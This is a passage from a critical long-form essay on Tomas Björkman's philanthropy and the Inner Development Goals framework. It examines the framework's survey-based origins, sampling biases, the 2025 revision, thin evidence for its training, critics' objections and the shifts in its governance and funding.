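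Björkman has been a trustee since the charity was registered on 30 November 2016, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society*. Rowson is both a trustee and the charity's paid chief executive. Until October 2025 the only other trustee was Ian Christie, so Björkman was one of two unpaid trustees who could supervise Rowson. OpenCharities' *Perspectives On Systems, Souls And Society* lists two more trustees who have joined since, Joy Whyte and Simone Bolshaw.

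### A retreat on a phone

Björkman thinks a large part of the population has to develop, and retreats reach people slowly. A centre that took fifty people a week would reach 2,600 a year, while a tenth of a single year group of young Swedes, the share he admires the folk high schools for reaching, is about 12,000. An app can reach more people, which is the argument for 29k, later renamed Aware. His foundation created the free, open-source app with the Norrsken Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that backs social entrepreneurs.

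The app is meant to reproduce exercises that facilitators have used for decades at places such as Esalen and Ekskäret. One is the sharing circle, in which a few people talk about something personal while the others listen. 29k runs these circles over video. In 2020 Björkman told Fuller that this worked "very, very well" and sometimes produced shifts as deep as those at a retreat, though he called the results promising but early.

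In the same answer he said that an app can awaken an interest in personal development and help with part of it. But if deep change still takes a real retreat, as he believes, an app that reached millions would mostly create demand for retreats, which somebody would have to pay for. Björkman doesn't expect the market to pay. He told Breidenbach that he had seen too many social entrepreneurs burn out trying to make their ideas sell. He said politics would have to step in, but if public money paid for the retreats, taxpayers would want to know what they achieve.

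### "You just know"

Björkman doesn't use performance indicators in his philanthropy. He told Breidenbach that what the world most urgently needs is qualitative and "can't or shouldn't be measured", and that "you just know" whether a project is good for society.

He has a point about bad indicators. If a foundation paid Protus for each camper who reported personal growth, the leaders would soon learn to get campers to report it. Perspectiva reports its views and subscriber numbers, which are easy to collect but measure only attention. An institute that half-jokingly calls itself "an urgent one hundred year project" can't show results quickly, and a donor who insisted on them would probably end up funding only safe and shallow work.

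"You just know" is still not a good alternative. Björkman chooses the projects, likes the people who run them and believes in the theory behind them, so he is badly placed to notice when one isn't working. He is also less likely to hear from people who got nothing from a retreat than from those who enjoyed it.

His position is also hard to reconcile with the psychology he draws on. If the interview scores behind Kegan's stages are good enough to show that adults develop, researchers can also use them to check whether a camp or course helps. Björkman even told Fuller that he wanted researchers to upload exercises to 29k and study how they worked for different people.

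Testing a youth camp fairly would not be very difficult. If 200 teenagers applied for 100 places, Protus could assign the places by lottery and ask both groups the same questions a year later. With 100 in each group, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which would move an average teenager from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Detecting an effect half that size would require 400 in each group, so a small organisation would have to combine several summers. That would take more time and money, but the benefit could still be measured.

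Perspectiva's own experience shows that even a crude number such as subscription income, which doesn't measure inner growth, can be a better guide than reported enthusiasm. Its *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2023) describes an online community, launched that autumn, that "was met with enthusiasm" and had more than 60 members paying £20 a month. Sixty members would have paid £14,400 over a full year. Subscriptions of all kinds brought in £7,599 in 2023 and only £626 in 2024, when the charity cut back its online activity because people were tired of it.

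Björkman can spend his own money on hunches. Venture investors do something similar, but they eventually find out which of their companies failed. Without some equivalent, Björkman can't learn much from his failures, and nobody else can tell whether his successes are worth copying.

### Publishers and interviewers

Björkman also has close ties to many of the people who have published and interviewed him. He co-founded both his Swedish publisher, Fri Tanke, and Perspectiva, which published *The World We Create* in English with help from Whitefox, a company that produces and distributes books for a fee. He made his grant to Perspectiva in 2019, the year the book came out, but the charity's accounts don't connect the two and show only about £3,000 of publishing costs that year.

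He was an investor in Rebel Wisdom, the media channel on which Fuller interviewed him. Fuller disclosed this at the beginning of the interview, and Emerge, which Björkman had helped to start, then published the edited conversation. Breidenbach had been on a retreat on his island and had helped to organise an event at his Berlin loft. Perspectiva has published an essay co-written by Vervaeke, who also interviewed him. It has also published a book by Indra Adnan, a co-founder of The Alternative UK, which ran the excerpt from *The World We Create*.

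Small intellectual movements often work this way, since the few people interested in a subject publish, fund and interview one another. Björkman's ties are mostly in the open, but they weaken the usual signs of approval. For example, his books lack the assurance, which an independent publisher provides, that at least one editor with no stake in the author thought them worth publishing.

Friendly interviewers may also let mistakes through. In the published version of their interview, Fuller did not question Björkman's inflated figure for Sweden's folk high schools. A stranger might have missed the error too, but would have had less reason to be gentle. Hagens, who has no obvious tie to Björkman, did put a counterexample to him.

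Perspectiva has the strongest outside endorsement. Fetzer had no need to please Björkman and gave it far more than he did. 360Giving's *Perspectives on Systems, Souls and Society* records five grants to it, totalling £520,000, from the J J Charitable Trust, a British grant-maker. McGilchrist, already a well-known author, chose its press for his largest work. But they were backing an institute that Rowson runs, and their support is little evidence of whether Björkman's own theory of social change is right.

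## The Inner Development Goals: how they were made and what they show

The Inner Development Goals (IDGs) have spread Björkman's belief in inner development more widely than anything else he has helped to start. They are a list of qualities, including self-awareness, humility and courage, meant to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that the United Nations adopted in 2015.

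### Why the SDGs are behind schedule

The argument for the IDGs starts from the world's failure to stay on track for the SDGs, which hardly anyone disputes. *Inner Development Goals*, a 2023 article by Ankrah, Bristow and colleagues in *Field Actions Science Reports*, cites an estimate that the world was on track to meet fewer than 20 percent of the SDG targets. All four authors worked for the IDG organisation. They argue that humanity already has the resources and technology it needs but may lack the mental capacity to use them well, because evolution prepared people for immediate threats and not for slow, abstract ones.

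*‘The World Knows What Must Be Done’* (Russell, 2026), a news report on the latest yearly assessment of the SDGs, lists more ordinary obstacles to progress, namely economic uncertainty, climate change, conflict and geopolitical tension. A supporter of the IDGs could answer that wars and short-sighted budgets also begin in people's minds, but so does everything else people do, so this doesn't show that a lack of inner skills is what holds progress back. Between 1990 and 2015 the world more than halved the death rate of children under five, mostly with vaccines, better nutrition and basic health care, and without any programme of inner development.

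Three Swedish organisations started the project: the Ekskäret Foundation, the app-maker 29k and the sustainability consultancy The New Division. In April 2019 a group of scholars of adult development, including Robert Kegan, had met on the foundation's island and written a manifesto on the need to support human growth in adults. According to the project's 2021 report, Inner Development Goals, the talks that led to the IDGs in 2020 were begun by Erik Fernholm of 29k and by Hannah Boman and Jakob Trollbäck of The New Division. Trollbäck had led the design of the SDG logos. Björkman joined later. The group first presented the idea, then called the Inner Global Goals, at a digital conference at the Stockholm School of Economics. The project's website dates this to April 2020, and the 2021 report to May.

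### From 861 answers to 23 skills

Thomas Jordan, the researcher who wrote most of the Inner Development Goals report, acknowledges that the project had little money and did no thorough review of existing research. Instead, on 1 March 2021 it opened an online survey in which each person could name three to seven "abilities, qualities or skills" they believed essential for getting significantly closer to the SDGs.

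The project received 861 full responses. About half the respondents were Swedish, and another 30 percent came from elsewhere in Europe. Only 50 people, or 6 percent, came from Latin America, Africa or the developing countries of Asia, where most of the world's poorest people live. The sample also leaned towards people who develop others for a living, and those who train leaders are quite likely to think that the world needs better-trained leaders. Consultants, coaches, leadership trainers and HR managers made up 38 percent of the sample, and sustainability managers 5 percent.

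Jordan and an analyst, Maria Booth, sorted the answers separately. He had 36 categories and she had 22, some of them subdivided, and they judged the two sets to be very similar. They then merged related categories with the help of the steering group, which included Björkman. Several respondents had asked for factual knowledge, but the team left it out because the list was meant to cover non-technical skills. The team also left out frugality, which quite a few people had named, reasoning that living simply isn't a skill for changing society.

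This produced a draft of 22 items. In a second survey, 813 people chose and ranked the ten they thought most important. The team had planned to keep only the top seven to ten, but after discussion it kept all 22, including critical thinking, which had ranked outside the top ten. It also added a 23rd, sense-making, which had not been in the survey.

The wording changed a lot during the process, as the skill that came first shows. Respondents to the first survey wrote "collaboration" very often. After long discussions, the team renamed it "co-creation skills" to stress the creative side of working together, and added change management, which several people had listed. The published definition refers to building relationships with diverse stakeholders "characterized by psychological safety and genuine co-creation". This is narrower than the ordinary answer that people need to work together better,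 and it sounds more like the language of facilitators. It also partly defines co-creation in terms of itself.

As a scholar, Jordan would also have preferred to separate trainable skills from attitudes and from a person's sense of identity. The project instead chose five dimensions (being, thinking, relating, collaborating and acting) that practitioners would find easier to remember, and he accepts that theoretical precision sometimes had to give way to broad appeal. The first survey had opened little more than ten weeks before the public launch on 12 May 2021.

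A survey like this can show what interested people believe, and Jordan warns that the list is probably biased towards the views of Westerners who already cared about leadership or sustainability. A larger problem is that the survey started from the premise that inner skills are essential, so it could not test whether they are. Respondents were asked only for abilities, qualities and skills, and could not answer that a carbon tax, debt relief or an end to a war would do more.

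### The 2025 revision

The organisation tried to correct the Western bias with a second, global study, for which Ankrah and colleagues expected 100,000 responses. The resulting *Inner Development Guide* (Inner Development Goals Foundation, 2025) draws on about 21,000 people in 165 countries and the work of 25 research teams. Its reach is much wider, but coverage is still thin in many places. The plan in Inner Development Goals' *IDG Survey 2024* was for as many countries as possible to collect at least 500 responses before their analysis began. With about 21,000 responses in all, no more than about 40 of the 165 countries can have reached 500.

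The new list has 25 items, five in each dimension.

| Dimension | Skills in 2021 | Changes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Being | Inner compass; integrity and authenticity; openness and learning mindset; self-awareness; presence | None |
| Thinking | Critical thinking; complexity awareness; perspective skills; sense-making; long-term orientation and visioning | Systems thinking replaces complexity awareness; creativity moves here from Acting; sense-making disappears |
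| Relating | Appreciation; connectedness; humility; empathy and compassion | Forgiveness is new |
| Collaborating | Communication; co-creation; inclusive mindset and intercultural competence; trust; mobilisation | Relationship-building replaces trust |
| Acting | Courage; creativity; optimism; perseverance | Optimism becomes hope and optimism; resilience replaces perseverance; conscious use of resources and proactivity are new |

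Frugality, excluded in 2021, returned after a wider survey as part of "conscious use of resources". The lists are otherwise very similar, and 22 of the original 23 items remain in some form. This similarity is limited evidence that people worldwide agree with what a mostly Swedish and European group had found, because the research teams sorted the new answers under the five existing dimensions and were instructed to take the old skills into account for consistency. The organisation also recruited respondents partly through its own partners and local groups, which may have favoured people who already liked the idea, a bias that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

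The purpose has widened too. In 2021 the project asked only what the SDGs required, and distinguished its list from frameworks for leading a satisfying life. In the new survey it asked what people need for a sustainable future, and the Guide offers skills for living "meaningful lives in harmony with one another and our planet". This aim is more modest in one way, because it has no 2030 deadline against which it could be judged a failure.

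### Does the training work?

No published study seems to have tested whether IDG training brings a company, town or country closer to any of the SDGs. The existing research mostly measures what participants say about themselves.

The largest effort is a leadership programme, Global Leadership for Sustainable Development. Wamsler and Janss (2025) describe how academics, leadership experts and sustainability specialists built it to turn the IDG framework into a course. About 100 people took part in 2023, and about 90 attended at least three modules. In the survey afterwards, 97 percent said they would recommend the course and 95 percent reported doing more for the SDGs. These are good signs that people valued the programme, but people who sign up for such a course may already intend to do more, and those who liked it least may not have answered the survey. Wamsler is also one of the IDGs' scientific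 advisers, and Janss is among the organisation's listed collaborators.

Researchers in Britain made a more informative comparison, between a 15-hour climate course and nine hours of coaching, each spread over ten weeks. The two groups began with similar scores on an assessment based on the IDGs. By the end, the coached group had improved significantly (p = 0.004) and the climate group had not. If the programmes were equally effective, a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The result is evidence for that kind of coaching, and the IDGs were used to measure its effect. It is unknown whether the higher scores led to lower emissions.

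A study of mindfulness training, which resembles the IDG skill of presence, suggests why that matters. Both the mindfulness group and the comparison group became more favourable to protecting the environment and cut the emissions from their food. But neither group's overall carbon footprint or score for environmentally friendly behaviour changed. Since the groups changed together, the lower food emissions can't be attributed to the mindfulness training.

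Research also links inner qualities to behaviour without any training. Stenfors, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Nature connectedness and other transformative qualities associated with pro-environmental attitudes*, report that people who feel connected to nature tend to act more sustainably. The link is believable, but the causation could run the other way, since someone who volunteers to restore a wetland may feel closer to nature as a result.

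### Andersen's objections and Björkman's reply

In her December 2024 statement disputing the authorship of *The Nordic Secret*, Andersen also called the IDGs either "complete nonsense" or "a harmful misuse of developmental psychology". Her main objection is that nobody can set goals for another person's inner development. A teacher can choose what to offer, but each student will take something different from it. She compares trying to determine the outcome in advance to the Soviet Union's effort to create a "Soviet Man".

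This is too sweeping. Schools set out to teach critical thinking, which is on the IDG list, and nobody considers that oppressive. The Soviet comparison is far-fetched, because the IDG organisation can't compel anyone to do anything. But employers have more power, and companies are among the list's main users. If a manager graded staff on humility or optimism, they would soon learn to fake these qualities, and Andersen's warning would apply.

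Björkman replied a week later that the IDGs don't prescribe specific methods. That doesn't really answer Andersen, who thinks an educator should define the input and leave the outcome open. A list of desirable qualities with no prescribed method does the opposite. A better reply would have been that the IDGs set no levels, deadlines or tests for anyone, so they are hardly goals in the sense that the SDGs are.

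This makes the name, Andersen's second complaint, harder to defend. She considers it unethical to appropriate the SDGs, and people could easily mistake the IDGs for a United Nations programme. She is less fair when she says that their inventors have lately retreated to calling them "a communication strategy", because Jordan wrote in 2021 that the project was meant for mass communication and was not mainly scholarly.

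Andersen also objects that Björkman misrepresented her work and that nobody asked her permission to use it to promote the IDGs. People may cite a published book without asking, and Björkman was a credited co-author of this one. But she has good reason to mind if audiences took her name on the cover as an endorsement.

Björkman answers that the IDGs build on neither Bildung nor developmental psychology. He calls the Nordic story an interesting historical case and, for the IDGs, nothing more. This is hard to reconcile with what his colleagues Ankrah et al. had written a year earlier, that the Nordic perspective was "instrumental in shaping the IDG initiative". They also spend several paragraphs on *The Nordic Secret* and repeat Björkman's improbable figure of 150 Swedish folk high schools around 1900. Jan Artem Henriksson, one of the four who wrote the paper, was then running the IDG organisation.

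The denial is even weaker for developmental psychology. According to the Inner Development Goals report, the founders believed that research on adult development held "sorely needed" knowledge. They consulted Kegan, who is still a scientific adviser, and Jordan says that adult development theory shaped his own understanding of the skills. Björkman is right in the narrower sense that the items came from survey answers and nobody has to accept Kegan's stages to use them. But developmental psychology gave the founders their reason for making a list, and *The Nordic Secret* gave them a story to promote it with.

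### Too thin or too safe

Other critics think the IDGs commit to too little, rather than imposing too much as Andersen fears. In Good Leadership's *Why the IDGs must fail*, the leadership writer Otti Vogt complains that they offer no account of what a good person or a just society is, and that a list assembled from popular answers can't supply one. He thinks the result is a wellness programme for elites that helps people adapt to institutions they ought to change.

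One of his readers replied that useful skills needn't come with a complete philosophy, and that people can find their morals elsewhere. This seems right for a skill such as listening, but less convincing for the list as a whole, because several of the skills serve bad purposes equally well. Jordan himself notes that people can use the ability to win trust or mobilise others for destructive ends. He relies on another item on the list, the "inner compass", to prevent this, but nothing ensures that someone who learns to mobilise others will also develop one.

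Rowson, Björkman's co-founder at Perspectiva, makes a similar point in *The Inner Development Goals on Trial* (Perspectiva, 2024), an imaginary court case with five charges and a reply to each. He calls the belief that more developed people are better people the "growth-to-goodness" fallacy, and names the political strategists Steve Bannon and Dominic Cummings as men with complex minds whose effect on democracy he deplores. His most pointed charge is that large companies support the IDGs because the IDGs don't threaten them. The defendant answers that inner change is necessary but not sufficient, and that a familiar, cheerful message can lead people to deeper work later. Rowson describes himself as a critical friend and leaves the verdict to his readers. One way to decide would be to ask the partner companies which profitable activity they have given up because of the training.

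The organisation answers its critics on its website. Its *Inner Development Guide* responds to the charge that the IDGs are self-centred by saying that the capacities often belong to groups and systems, though Jordan admitted in 2021 that the project had not yet seriously explored this. The organisation says only that discussion and research continue on whether empathy can be measured without self-reports. It also claims that the Guide represents "the world's collective understanding" of the skills needed, but 21,000 volunteers are far too few to establish that.

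### Growth, ownership and Björkman's place

The IDGs have spread quickly, whatever their scientific standing. The organisation counted over 350 local groups, or hubs, in 2023 and now counts more than 850 in over 95 countries. Ministers in Costa Rica formally adopted the framework, and the corporate partners include IKEA, Google and Volvo. The 2023 summit brought 1,200 people to a Stockholm arena and another 7,000 online, according to UTS, an Australian university. Shortly before the next summit, in October 2024, the White House invited two of the IDGs' leaders to a meeting. These figures measure interest, and a hub may be anything from a busy group to a few friends who meet now and then.

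The project first belonged to Björkman's Ekskäret Foundation. In 2021 a company wholly owned by the foundation held the project's money. Firms such as Ericsson, Spotify and IKEA made donations, and people contributed a good deal of unpaid work. The founders planned to move the project to its own foundation, and did so in November 2023. Eight organisations set up the new Inner Development Goals Foundation, including Ekskäret, 29k, The New Division, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and the Swiss business school IMD. IMD (2023) presented its part as a way to improve leadership development. The new foundation's subsidiary, a company that may pay only limited dividends, holds the intellectual property and manages the finances. The survey page still lists the "Oak Island Foundation" as the company's sole owner, but this is probably an English name for Ekskäret left over from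 before the change.

The subsidiary also received $259,325 for work between August 2023 and March 2025, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Inner Development and Human Flourishing Ecosystems to Accelerate the Sustainable Development Goals*. The funding therefore no longer comes only from companies and Björkman's circle.

The organisation has since begun to loosen its central control. Lind, Fernholm and Aliana (2025), in *IDG Collective Learning, Oct-Dec 2025*, announced that it would organise itself differently during 2026 and asked members where decisions felt "blocked or too centralised". Santacroce's notes from a members' call, *IDG is growing up*, record a move away from big summits and a suggestion that the community should elect its leaders instead of leaving control with the founders. Only 50 people had answered the questionnaire by then, and the co-founders' views were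 among those still missing. A later event was much smaller than a summit. Inner Development Goals' *IDG Business Forum 2026* offered 50 leaders two days in the Stockholm archipelago in September for €1,830 each.

Björkman's formal role has shrunk during this change. In September 2025 the Inner Development Goals website listed him on the supervisory board. By June 2026 it listed him instead as one of sixteen strategic advisers. Trollbäck had made the same move, which suggests a general reshuffle more than a quarrel with Björkman. He still has an indirect link through the Ekskäret Foundation, which he chairs. The supervisory board's chair, Caroline Stiernstedt Sahlborn, represented that foundation when she chaired the original steering group in 2021.
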